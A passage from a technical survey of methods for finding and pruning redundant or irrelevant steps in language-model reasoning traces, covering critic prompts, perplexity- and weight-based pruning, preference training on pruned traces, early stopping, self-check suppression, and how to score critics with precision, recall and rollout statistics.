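He and colleagues compared their model's verdicts with GPT-4o's on 300 examples from each of three datasets. Agreement rose from 60–74% to 78–81% over four rounds of training. GPT-4o is an imperfect standard, since about 21% of its verdicts were wrong when it judged its own final answers in a separate test. In the same test, 31% of the trained model's verdicts were wrong, mostly because it accepted wrong answers. The critique training still seems to have been useful, since leaving it out lowered question-answering accuracy by 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points.

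The closest comparison with human judgement is in *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), where evaluators scored each sentence of a medical explanation partly on its contribution to the answer. A human and a model agreed on 84.8% of the step judgements, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.709. The scores also covered agreement with a reference solution, so these figures don't measure agreement on necessity alone.

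### Steps that cite their premises

A prompt can also make the generator do some of the work in advance by citing the premises of each step as it writes. In 2023, Ling, Fang and colleagues, in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced a format for this called Natural Program. The model first numbers the facts in the question, then gives each reasoning step a number and a list of the statements it uses. Ana's trace might look like this:

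1. Pens cost $3.
2. Pads cost $5.
3. Ana buys 4 pens and 2 pads.
4. She pays with $50.
5. How much change does she get?
6. (by 1, 3) The pens cost 12.
7. (by 2, 3) The pads cost 10.
8. (by 1, 2) The shop sells two kinds of item.
9. (by 6, 7) The total is 22.
10. (by 6, 7, 9) Check: 12 + 10 = 22.
11. (by 4, 5, 9) The change is 28.

A short program can start at line 11 and follow the citations backwards to line 9, then to lines 6 and 7, and then to the facts in the question. It never reaches lines 8 and 10 (S3 and S5), so it can identify both as unused without a critic's judgement.

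The method depends on accurate citations. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, the model subtracts 0.35 inches from March's rainfall of 0.81 inches to get April's, but it cites only the source of the 0.35 inches. If the March figure had been a reasoning step, the program might have marked it as unused. Unnecessary citations cause the opposite error. For example, if line 11 also cited line 10, S5 would count as used.

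Asking for citations doesn't seem to make the answers worse. With GPT-3.5, accuracy in the new format was within three percentage points of ordinary chain-of-thought on five of six datasets and 11 points higher on the sixth.

Ling and colleagues designed the format for checking whether steps were valid. They tested GPT-3.5 on equal numbers of reasoning traces that human annotators had marked as valid or flawed. When the model judged a whole trace at once, it was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, because it judged almost every trace valid. When it judged one step at a time and saw only the cited premises, it was right 69% of the time. Showing it all the earlier statements reduced accuracy to 57%, and removing the worked example from the prompt reduced it to 53%. GPT-3.5 is old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models, but a worked example is easy to add to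 any labelling prompt.

Giving the critic only some of the steps helps it check validity but can hide redundancy. A critic given only S5, S1 and S2 can confirm that 12 + 10 = 22, but it can't detect that S4 already gave the total. The step checker in *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for physics calculations, has the same limit because it is given only one entry and the entries which that entry cites. A second reviewer in that system works back from the answer through the whole record, so it is better placed to find unused entries.

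Most traces come without citations, so a model has to add them afterwards. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) does this by identifying the premises of each step, then checks the step against those alone. Chen and colleagues similarly prompt a model to state which earlier steps the current one relies on and why each is necessary. Both methods are designed to find errors, but the links they produce could also reveal steps that nothing relies on.

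### Two prompts for Ana's trace

Redundancy and relevance are easier to judge separately. A short prompt for redundancy could read:

> Below are a question, some steps from a solution, and a target step. Do not solve the question or judge whether the target step is correct. Compare the target step only with the earlier steps shown. Does it add a result, reason or correction that they lack? Explain briefly, then answer ADDS, REPEATS or UNSURE. For REPEATS, list the steps that already contain its content.

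And one for relevance:

> Below are a question, some earlier steps from a solution and a target step. Do not solve the question. Ignore whether the target step is correct or repeats something. Use the earlier steps only to understand what the target step refers to. Does the target step concern something the answer could depend on? Name the part of the question involved, then answer BEARS, DOES NOT BEAR or UNSURE.

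Applying the instructions by hand, with all earlier steps visible, gives these labels:

| Step | Redundancy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| S1: The pens cost 12. | ADDS | BEARS |
| S2: The pads cost 10. | ADDS | BEARS |
| S3: The shop sells two kinds of item. | ADDS | DOES NOT BEAR |
| S4: The total is 22. | ADDS | BEARS |
| S5: Check: 12 + 10 = 22. | REPEATS S1, S2, S4 | BEARS |
| S6: The change is 28. | ADDS | BEARS |

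Only the relevance prompt catches S3. For S5, the critic lists three steps because the two prices are in S1 and S2 and the total is in S4. *CoTJudger* would allow the critic to name only one of them.

The labels for S5 change with the context:

| Steps visible besides S5 | Redundancy | Relevance | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ADDS | UNSURE | Nothing says what 12 and 10 are. |
| S1, S2 | ADDS | BEARS | S5 is the first step to give the total. |
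| S3, S4 | ADDS | BEARS | S5 shows the sum behind the 22. |
| S1 to S4 | REPEATS S1, S2, S4 | BEARS | The earlier steps contain all of S5. |
| S1 to S4, with S4 changed to "The total is 23" | ADDS | BEARS | S5 corrects the total. |

The third row shows the risk of a narrow window. It includes the total but not the two prices, so the critic treats the prices as new. If the prompt shows the whole trace but doesn't restrict the comparison to earlier steps, the critic could label S4 and S5 as repeats of each other, and a filter might delete both.

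### Typical failures

A model may not follow such instructions as literally as a person working by hand. A common risk is that it solves the problem instead of judging the step. Some verification prompts ask for this, including one in *Variation in Verification* (2025) that has the model solve the problem first and use its own solution as a reference. That is sensible for checking an answer, but for judging whether a step is necessary, it encourages the model to compare the trace with its own shorter solution. If that solution fits on one line, the model may decide that S1, S2 and S4 were all unnecessary.

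Telling the critic not to solve the problem may help, but a reasoning model could still solve it before writing its verdict. Requiring step numbers gives some protection. If the critic says that S1 repeats something, it has to name an earlier step that contains the price of the pens, and there isn't one. To keep the model from repairing the argument, the *ODSA* prompt requires it to mark a claim as "asserted" when the original derivation gives no support for it, and forbids it from supplying its own justification.

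The critic can also fail by labeling every check redundant, and telling it that the answer is correct may encourage this. The risk is greatest if the labels are used to train a model, because the model could learn to stop checking its work. A separate label such as "check, nothing found" would postpone the decision about whether to delete these steps.

Critics may also label wrong steps redundant, and *ATTNPO* instructs them to when the step makes no progress. Suppose Ana's trace contains "The pens cost 15" followed by "No, 4 × 3 is 12." Deleting the first sentence does little harm, but labelling it redundant confuses a mistake with repetition. *CoTJudger*'s graph also bypasses rejected steps, so its redundancy figures include mistakes as well as padding.

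The confusion does more damage when the error is never corrected and makes the total wrong. Under the redundancy prompt above, the step with the wrong price is labeled ADDS, so it stays in the trace and a separate correctness check can still catch it. A critic that calls the step redundant removes the evidence of where the total went wrong but leaves the wrong total in the trace.

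## Removing the flagged steps and testing the result

A label only proposes a deletion. Before removing the step, a person or a program has to check whether the rest of the trace needs it, and afterwards whether the shortened trace still leads to the answer. The procedure has five stages:

1. Flag a step as redundant or irrelevant.
2. Look for other steps that depend on it.
3. Delete it if none do, or if a remaining step supplies the same content.
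4. Give the model the question and the shortened trace, and have it answer again.
5. Compare the new answer with the old one, and restore the step if the answer has got worse.

For S3 this is quick. No other step mentions kinds of item, so S3 can go, and the model should still answer 28.

Steps can depend on each other's wording as well as their logic. *Pru-CoT* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a trace about how many matches a knockout tournament with n players needs. One step tests the idea with two, three and four players. The paper's scoring method gave this step a weight of zero, but the model that made the final cuts kept it. The step before it introduces some small examples, and a later step gives "another example", which would make no sense if the first examples were removed.

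### Deleting one step at a time

S4 gives the total and S5 checks it. Either can go, but only while the other stays:

| Deleted | Steps left | Does the argument hold? |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | S1, S2, S3, S4, S6 | Yes, S4 gives the total |
| S4 | S1, S2, S3, S5, S6 | Yes, S5 gives the total |
| S4 and S5 | S1, S2, S3, S6 | No, the prices are followed by the change with no total between them |

Removing S5 makes S4 necessary, so S4's old label is out of date. The safe method is to delete one step, relabel the rest, and repeat until no removable steps are left.

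This takes many calls, since a trace with 40 removable steps needs about 41 rounds of labelling. Testing every combination of deletions would take far more, because six steps have 64 combinations and 100 steps have about 10³⁰.

Steps that only repeat earlier ones can all be removed in one round. The redundancy prompt for Ana's trace compares each step only with earlier ones, so the critic should never flag the first statement of a point. If S5 repeats S4 and a later recap repeats S5, S5 and the recap can both be removed because S4 stays. This fails if the critic mislabels the first statement, and it doesn't work for labels based on whether the argument would hold without the step.

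The order of deletion can also change the length of the result. Suppose the model had added a recap after S2: "So the pens cost 12 and the pads cost 10." A filter that works backwards from the end deletes the recap and keeps S1 and S2. A filter that works forwards deletes S1, then S2, and keeps the recap. No other step can be deleted from either result, but the first is one step longer. It may still be better for a reader, because it keeps each price in the step where the model worked it out.

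### Testing the shortened trace

An unchanged answer is, on its own, weak evidence that the removed steps were unnecessary. If S6 is still in the trace, the model can copy the 28 from it, so the test should leave out any step that states the answer. A strong model can also solve Ana's problem from the question alone, and will probably answer 28 whichever steps are removed. Running the question without the trace shows how much the steps contribute.

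Answers also vary from run to run. A model that is right 80% of the time with the full trace will still be wrong in one run out of five, so each version of the trace needs many runs. Deleting the same number of steps at random is a useful comparison. If that does as little harm as deleting the steps the critic flagged, the result is not evidence that the critic's labels are correct.

The simplest use of a pruned trace is as context for the answer. The closest evidence comes from *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, where removing every logically unneeded step usually barely changed accuracy. Feng and colleagues improved answers by deleting failed branches, but only in traces that had already gone wrong. For an ordinary trace, then, the likely benefit of pruning is a shorter input for whatever process uses it next.

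### Asking the critic or measuring the effect

A critic's label is a verbal judgement about the text. The alternative is to measure what happens to the model's predictions when a step disappears. Cui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of N tokens,

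perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens).

A step counts as critical if removing it raises perplexity significantly. In Ana's trace, removing S5 should make the remaining text only slightly harder to predict, because S4 still contains the total. Removing S4 as well should then make the 28 in S6 harder to predict, at least for a weak model. Liu, Ma and colleagues describe the method as pruning iteratively, so it may detect that S4 has become necessary after S5 is removed. Cui and colleagues use the shortened traces as worked examples in a prompt or as training data, and report a better balance between accuracy and length.

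*Pru-CoT* allows a direct comparison between the two kinds of label. The method gives every step a weight between 0 and 1 and blends the step with a meaningless filler, a full stop, so that the model receives the original step at weight 1 and only the filler at weight 0. All weights start at 0.5. The method then adjusts them together, keeping the model frozen, to make the written solution as easy to predict as possible. Steps that end below 0.5 become candidates for deletion, and a second model, prompted with the question, the trace and the solution, decides which to remove.

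Liu, Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student model on 2,051 traces from DeepSeek-R1, pruned in different ways, and tested it on three sets of competition problems:

| Training traces | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 60.5% | 5,227 |
| Pruned by prompt alone | 60.6% | 5,092 |
| Pruned by weight alone | 64.2% | 4,843 |
| Pruned by weight, then prompt | 65.3% | 4,871 |

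The three pruned versions each removed a fifth of the steps or slightly more, so the difference between them comes mainly from which steps they removed. The verbal labels alone did almost nothing for accuracy, but they helped once the weights had been used to keep the important steps, perhaps because the prompted model then mainly had to keep the text coherent.

The comparison is a little unfair to verbal labels because the critic was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its prompt for the full method told it to prune whenever it was in doubt. But when a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, made the final cuts, the student's accuracy fell. Liu, Ma and colleagues suspect that the stronger model deleted steps that were obvious to it but that the student needed. The tests also capped each response at about 8,000 tokens, so some of the gain may come from shorter responses finishing within the limit.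 Pruning didn't help a smaller student, whose accuracy was 48.8% with unpruned traces and 48.1% with pruned ones.

Measured labels can also be wrong. In the tournament trace, a step that only tries the formula on five players received the maximum weight of 1, although the formula was already established. Steps get higher weights when they make the written solution easier to predict, whether or not they are needed for the argument.

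### Training a model on its pruned traces

A model trained on shortened traces can write shorter ones from the start. *Your Reasoning Model Knows What Counts* (Ma, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called SGP-CoT (self-guided pruning), which uses the model's own predictions to choose what to cut, without having the model write a verdict on any step.

They first sample several responses to each problem and keep those with correct answers. A program divides each trace at lines that begin with one of the model's ten most common opening words, such as "Wait", "So" or "But". It then computes two scores for each step i. Writing L for the average log-probability per token, they are

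answer impact = L(answer, given the whole trace) − L(answer, given the trace without step i)

coherence impact = L(step i + 1, given steps 1 to i) − L(step i + 1, given steps 1 to i − 1).

Answer impact measures how much a step helps the model predict the correct answer, and coherence impact measures how much it helps the model predict the next step. The default threshold for answer impact is 0.01, which means that the step makes each token of the answer about 1% more probable on average. The default for coherence impact is 0.5, which means that the step makes each token of the next step about 65% more probable on average. The coherence threshold is much higher because a step usually affects the text right after it more than an answer many steps away.

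The method always keeps the first step and any step that reaches the answer threshold. A step that reaches only the coherence threshold goes into a buffer, and the method keeps the buffer if an answer-critical step follows. It deletes a step that reaches neither threshold, and in the published algorithm this also empties the buffer. Some invented scores for Ana's trace show how the rule works:

| Step | Answer impact | Coherence impact | Result |
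|---|---|---|---|
| S1: The pens cost 12. | – | – | Kept as the first step |
| S2: The pads cost 10. | 0.004 | 0.7 | Buffered, then lost when S3 empties the buffer |
| S3: The shop sells two kinds of item. | 0.000 | 0.1 | Deleted |
| S4: The total is 22. | 0.003 | 0.8 | Buffered, then kept because of S6 |
| S5: Check: 12 + 10 = 22. | 0.002 | 0.6 | Buffered, then kept because of S6 |
| S6: The change is 28. | 0.030 | – | Kept |

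S4 and S5 both have a low answer impact because removing either one leaves the other to support the answer. With these scores, the buffer prevents them from both being deleted. But the irrelevant S3 causes S2, which the argument needs, to be deleted, and the redundant S5 remains. Real scores could give a better result. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scoring steps individually misses cases where several weak steps matter jointly, and that testing every combination would take too much computation.

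The training data consists of about 1,500 pairs of responses, each with a preferred and a rejected response. In roughly three fifths of the pairs, the preferred response is a pruned correct trace and the rejected one is the original. In the rest, a short correct response is preferred to a longer incorrect one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Ma and colleagues add an ordinary imitation term to keep training stable.

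For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the results were:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.3% | 52.7% | 10,400 | 6,965 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 48.5% | 50.8% | 8,213 | 5,692 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 92.0% | 93.4% | 2,793 | 1,687 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 84.9% | 85.7% | 532 | 414 |

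Average response time fell by 44%. Four other models also wrote shorter traces on every test, and the largest loss of accuracy was 2 percentage points.

The best evidence that the scores matter is a comparison with random pruning. When Ma and colleagues deleted steps at the same rate but chose them at random, accuracy after training fell to 40.3% on AIME 2024 and 88.8% on MATH-500. On the grade-school problems it was 85.7%, the same as with the scores. Choosing steps carefully therefore seems to matter on hard problems but hardly at all on easy ones, so easy problems are a poor test of any pruning method.

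Ma and colleagues also argue that a model is the best judge of which of its own reasoning steps are redundant. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 52.7% on AIME 2024 when it chose its own cuts, 49.7% when a smaller model chose them, and 44.0% when a larger model from the same family did. But the larger model's cuts also shortened responses more, by 47% instead of 33%, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of which model chose the cuts from the effect of how much was cut. In a separate test, traces a model had pruned itself were less disrupted, as measured by that model, than traces pruned by others. This result is partly circular, because the method chooses cuts that disturb the same model's predictions as little as possible.

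In *ChainPrune*, Pan and colleagues sample 16 solutions to each problem and merge steps that mean the same thing, which turns the solutions into a tree with shared steps and separate branches. They merge two similarly worded steps only if swapping one for the other doesn't make the model less certain about the text. They then search the tree for a correct path that is short in both tokens and steps, and train the model to prefer it.

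They count both tokens and steps because fewer tokens don't guarantee fewer steps. The correct solution with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps for only 34% of problems. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the fewest tokens cut its correct AIME 2024 responses from 7,346 to 6,144 tokens, but raised the number of steps from 253 to 306 because the model split its reasoning into smaller pieces.

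After training with *ChainPrune*, the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 92.4% to 93.0%, while its responses fell from 4,621 to 2,643 tokens and from 146 to 72 steps. A panel of three judge models counted 132 redundant steps before training and 45 afterwards. Some of that drop would follow from halving the number of steps. Relative to the number of steps, redundancy fell by only about 30%, and that figure is rough because the judges divided the traces into steps differently.

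*DRP* (Jiang, Li and Ferraro, 2025) uses verbal judgements by a stronger model, GPT-4o, to decide what to cut from a student model's reasoning. GPT-4o divides the student's trace into steps according to the skill each one uses, such as arithmetic or comparison, and then keeps, deletes, rewrites or merges them. The student learns by imitating the edited traces. On grade-school problems, the 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 91.7% to 94.1% while its reasoning shrank from 917 to 328 tokens. On AIME 2024, it solved 15 of 30 problems both before and after this training, but used 43% fewer tokens afterwards.

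*DRP* suggests that verbal labels can produce good training data when the critic is capable. It doesn't isolate the effect of deleting steps, though, because GPT-4o also rewrites the remaining steps more concisely. Imitating pruned traces alone didn't work for Ma and colleagues, whose model wrote 67% more on AIME 2024 when they left out the preference training. GPT-4o's rewriting may explain the difference.

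### Stopping when the steps start to repeat

Redundancy can also be a signal to stop the model before it writes more unnecessary tokens. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026), five reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching the answer they eventually gave. The paper's system, PUMA, checks for steps that repeat the previous step.

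PUMA compares each new reasoning step with the previous one using a small embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the two steps are similar enough, PUMA interrupts the reasoning to ask for a trial answer. It stops the reasoning model once two trial answers agree and the model is highly confident in them. A fallback rule ends long runs of repetition if the model has already produced a reasonably confident answer.

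Across five models and five sets of problems, PUMA cut token use by an average of 26.2% without lowering average accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.2% with 35.6% fewer tokens. The gain came entirely from two AIME exams with 30 problems each. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points on MATH-500 and by 2.0 points on another olympiad set, so it is fairer to describe this model's accuracy as roughly unchanged than as improved.

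Neither repetition nor a stable answer is a reliable signal on its own that a model can stop reasoning. When Min and colleagues asked for trial answers after every step instead of only after repetition, accuracy fell from 60.2% to 56.1%. When they dropped the confidence requirement, it fell to 53.7%. In another analysis, they cut off full traces once the model had given the same trial answer three times in a row. That answer was wrong 64% of the time, and in over half of those cases the model would have corrected it by continuing.

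They also replaced the embedding model with a prompted critic that labeled each step as redundant or not. It rarely flagged a step, and saved only 8.2% of tokens on two models, compared with 27.9% for the embedding model. Fine-tuning the critic raised the saving to 39.9% but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. The critic had only 0.6 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the large models people would normally use.

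Five of the methods used the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which makes a rough comparison possible on MATH-500:

| Source | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | SGP-CoT | 92.0% | 93.4% | 40% |
| Pan and colleagues | ChainPrune | 92.4% | 93.0% | 43% |
| Jiang and colleagues | DRP | 92.4% | 93.0% | 28% |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues | Pru-CoT | 80.2% | 82.6% | 17% |
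| Min and colleagues | PUMA | 90.0% | 89.6% | 39% |

The "before" figure for *Pru-CoT* comes from the model trained on unpruned traces, and the teams used different length limits, so the small differences between methods mean little. All five methods shortened the responses considerably with little or no loss of accuracy, whether they chose the cuts by a verbal judgement, a measurement or a similarity score.

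### Self-checks

Checks like S5 are the most common target for pruning. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often these checks change anything. GPT-5 read traces from four reasoning models on competition problems and marked the steps where those models reflected on their own reasoning. These reflections often made up a third or more of the steps. For Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of them rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others reconsidered the approach.

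About 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result. Reflection was also most frequent on the easiest set of problems.

Even if only 10% of checks find an error, a trace with 20 checks contains two corrections on average. To measure the harm from losing these corrections, Long and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect the start of a recheck, then inserted a sentence to tell the model that the result needed no further checking. In one condition, they did this for every detected recheck. In another, they first looked up 30 similar rechecks from past traces and intervened only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary.

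| Model | Accuracy with no intervention | Suppressing every recheck | Suppressing selected rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6%, with 11.4% less text | 81.4%, with 8.6% less text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2%, with 11.0% less text | 65.8%, with 7.8% less text |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2%, with 12.7% less text | 83.5%, with 8.9% less text |

Suppressing everything lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. Selective suppression kept most of the saving, and accuracy fell by less than a point on one model and rose slightly on the other two. The 85–95% figure may not hold everywhere, because GPT-5 labelled about 30% of the rechecks in the collection of past rechecks, which came from other competition problems, as necessary.

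These results concern checks the model never got to finish. Deleting a check from a completed trace is safer because its outcome is known. An editor can delete S5 if it confirmed the total, but if S5 corrected the total, the editor should keep it and delete S4 instead.

A model trained on pruned traces may learn to skip the occasional check that would have corrected a wrong answer. Keeping some checks in the training data, especially those that found errors, seems a sensible precaution.

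### What a pruned trace can explain

A pruned trace can show that an argument supports the answer, but not that the model reached the answer that way, because the model wrote the full trace before answering. Suppose S4 had given the total as 23 and S5 had corrected it to 22. A pruned trace with a single step, "The total is 22", would be a better argument but would hide that the model had made a mistake and corrected it.

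Rewriting makes this worse. In *DRP*, GPT-4o turns the edited steps into fluent text in the student's own tone, which is useful for training, but a reader could easily mistake the result for the student's original reasoning. PUMA's shortened traces don't have this problem because the system only cuts off the end, and the model then answers from exactly the text that remains.

Having the model answer again from the pruned trace is only a partial test, because the model may ignore the trace and solve the problem from the question. One way to find out is to change a step, for example by editing S4 to give 23. If the answer then changes from 28 to 27, the model relied on S4. If it stays at 28, the model probably didn't.

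In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic used tests of this kind to compare ordinary chain-of-thought with two ways of splitting up a question (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*). In one, the model wrote sub-questions and answered them in a single text. In the other, called factored decomposition, the model answered the sub-questions in separate calls and combined the results in a final call. The team cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and counted how often the final answer changed. They also added misleading cues to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, to see how far these swayed the model. Factored decomposition was the most faithful method overall, while ordinary chain-of-thought was the most accurate.

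That work predates today's reasoning models, and later studies make the test results harder to interpret. The resilience described in *Thought Branches* means that an unchanged answer doesn't prove the original step had no effect. If a hint has already determined the answer, as in the experiment by Du and colleagues, even the full trace explains little. Deleted steps may also have shaped the text that remains, so anyone investigating how a model reached its answer needs the original trace, with the flagged steps marked but still in place.

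## Scoring the labels against ground truth

To check whether the critic labelled the steps correctly, we have to compare its labels with a reference, known as ground truth, because the answer can stay the same after pruning even if some labels are wrong. The reference can come from people who read the trace, from unnecessary steps deliberately added to it, or from resampling, where the generator continues many times from each point in the trace.

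These references suit different definitions of "unnecessary". Resampling measures only a step's effect on the model, so a critic that correctly keeps S1 because the argument needs it would score lower if the model could reach its answer without that step.

### Human labels

Human labels are the obvious reference for labels meant to help readers, but people often disagree about what a step is for. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), three annotators sorted steps into six functions, such as planning and verification. Pairs of annotators agreed on 63.2% of the steps on average, with a kappa of 0.470. In *MR-Align* (2025), two annotators gave each of 775 steps one or two labels. Their labels matched exactly on 51% of the steps, but on 83% one annotator's labels included all of the other's. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore depends on how strictly the labels have to match.

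People seem to agree more about mistakes. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which tests models on altered versions of familiar puzzles, pairs of evaluators agreed on 89–93% of their judgements about errors in reasoning steps. That figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, so the comparison is rough.

The most direct evidence on repetition comes from *ARBOR*, whose software records the results a model has established and flags steps that work one out again. Researchers reviewed a sample of these flags and confirmed 28 of the 44 they could decide on. One of them then judged 45 steps that only restated something and counted 21 as repetition: 16 of the 25 that restated the model's own results, but only 5 of the 20 that restated facts from the puzzle. In Ana's trace, "she pays with $50" would restate a fact from the puzzle. Unless the instructions cover such cases, each annotator has to make up a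 rule.

Missing context also causes some of the uncertainty. In 11 cases, the *ARBOR* reviewers couldn't decide whether the model had abandoned a line of reasoning that could still have worked. They settled nine of these after seeing the chain of results behind each line and the result of a program's check on it.

Taking a majority vote among annotators removes some individual error. A model in *AlphaDiana* agreed with single annotators 76.0% of the time on average, but with their majority 90.9% of the time. Using several annotators is expensive, however. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, report paying about $15 per annotated trace for the benchmark DeltaBench, with three annotators and two reviewers on each.

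### Planted faults

Planting faults avoids the disagreement, because whoever inserts an unnecessary step knows where it is. Lee and Yu inserted copies, asides and circular reasoning, and PRMBench, a benchmark for process reward models, includes planted redundancy among its faults. The method takes little effort and lets the tester choose the kind of fault and its position.

Planted faults tend to be easier to detect than natural ones. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of benchmarks for detecting false content that models make up, warns that good performance on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. One reason comes from *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), where the errors a language model wrote for planting often looked implausible or came with a statement that they were mistakes.

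Natural repetition can be much harder to detect. In one puzzle trace from *ARBOR*, step 88 re-derives step 68's result in different words. A search for repeated phrases finds no link between the two, and a comparison of meanings matches step 88 to the wrong earlier step.

The rest of the trace may also contain unnecessary steps. Suppose a tester adds "Ana is buying stationery" to Ana's trace and counts only that sentence as unnecessary. If a critic also flags S3 and S5, the tester will score both flags as false alarms, even though both steps are unnecessary. Precision on planted data is only meaningful if someone has checked the original steps.

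*Mycelium* also describes a compromise in which the tester keeps the model's own output but sets up conditions that make faults more likely. For redundancy, the tester could tell the generator to check every result twice, and could then label the extra checks. These would be in the model's own words, though still more common than in ordinary traces.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a set of traces contains 1,000 steps, of which 270 are unnecessary. That matches the 27% of trace sections that DeltaBench's annotators found not to be useful. The critic catches 80% of the unnecessary steps and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

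| | Unnecessary | Needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 216 | 73 | 289 |
| Not flagged | 54 | 657 | 711 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, 216/289 or about 75%. Recall is the share of unnecessary steps that the critic flags, 216/270 or 80%. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.77.

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A critic that flagged every step would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 27% and an F1 of only 0.43.

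F1 weights precision and recall equally, which is wrong for most pruning because deleting a needed step can break the argument, while keeping an unnecessary one just wastes some tokens.

### Damage per trace

A small error rate per section becomes a large one per trace. DeltaBench's traces have 16 sections on average, so about 12 are needed. If the filter has a 5% chance of wrongly deleting each needed section, and the errors are independent, all 12 would survive in 54% of traces (0.95¹²), and the other 46% would lose at least one.

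| Chance of deleting each needed step | Traces damaged, 12 needed steps | Traces damaged, 100 needed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 46% | 99% |
| 1% | 11% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 5% | 33% |

The critic in the worked example wrongly flags 10% of needed steps, so if errors were independent, it would damage nearly three quarters of the shorter traces despite its respectable F1. Real errors probably cluster, since a critic that misunderstands a problem may misjudge several steps in the same trace. Fewer traces would then be damaged, but each of those would lose more needed steps.

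### When few steps matter

Plain accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, is 87% in the worked example, but a critic that never flagged anything would still score 73%.

The problem is much worse when the steps that matter are rare. Du and colleagues used resampling to find which steps changed a small model's chance of reaching its answer, and only about 2% did. A critic that labeled every step unimportant would be right about 98% of the time, but a filter that used its labels would delete every step that mattered.

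The next table keeps the critic's abilities fixed, so that it always catches 80% of the steps it is looking for and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Only the share of such steps changes:

| Share of steps the critic should flag | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy if it flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 0.84 | 85% | 50% |
| 27% | 75% | 0.77 | 87% | 73% |
| 2% | 14% | 0.24 | 90% | 98% |

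In the bottom row, accuracy is at its highest even though the critic makes 98 false flags and only 16 correct ones. The top row shows another danger of planted faults. If they make up half of a test set, the critic's precision will be much higher there than on ordinary traces.

Developers who choose a prompt by accuracy can also end up with the one that is worse at telling relevant steps from irrelevant ones. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), specialists in mathematics teaching labelled each step of 200 solutions for relevance to the problem and for coherence. When one small judge model read whole solutions to grade-school problems, it matched the human relevance labels on 89.6% of steps, but its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for relevant and irrelevant steps, was only 0.523. When it saw nothing beyond the step it was judging, its accuracy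 fell to 87.8% but its macro-F1 rose to 0.588.

Some critics give each step a score instead of a label, and the user sets the threshold score for flagging a step. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) summarises performance over all thresholds. A common way to calculate it is to rank the steps by score and average the precision at each step that really is unnecessary. If a critic ranks Ana's steps S5, S2, S3, S4, S1, S6, from most to least likely to be unnecessary, the precision is 1/1 at S5 and 2/3 at S3, so the area is 0.83. In a large set, a random ranking scores about the share of steps that belong in the class, which is 0.27 in the worked example and 0.02 for Du and colleagues' rare steps. A PR-AUC of 0.2 would therefore be below chance in the worked example but ten times chance for the rare steps.

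A critic can score well on steps pooled from many traces without being able to compare steps within one trace. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge can do this by recognising hard problems or late positions in a trace. A pruning critic might likewise learn that late steps are often redundant and flag them with little regard to their content.

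### How many rollouts a label needs

Resampling needs no annotators, but it estimates a step's advantage from a limited number of continuations, or rollouts, before and after the step. The estimated values at both ends are noisy in the same way as a run of coin tosses. The number of rollouts needed at each end of the step is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × μ(1 − μ) / δ²,

where μ is the value and δ is the change to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, known as 80% power. For a change of 0.05 when the value is near 0.5,

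n ≈ 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 1,568,

or roughly 1,600 rollouts at each end. Halving the change to be detected quadruples the cost:

| Rollouts at each point | Smallest change detected with 80% power | Rollouts for a trace of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.49 | 1,616 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 5,050 |
| 392 | 0.10 | 39,592 |
| 1,568 | 0.05 | 158,368 |

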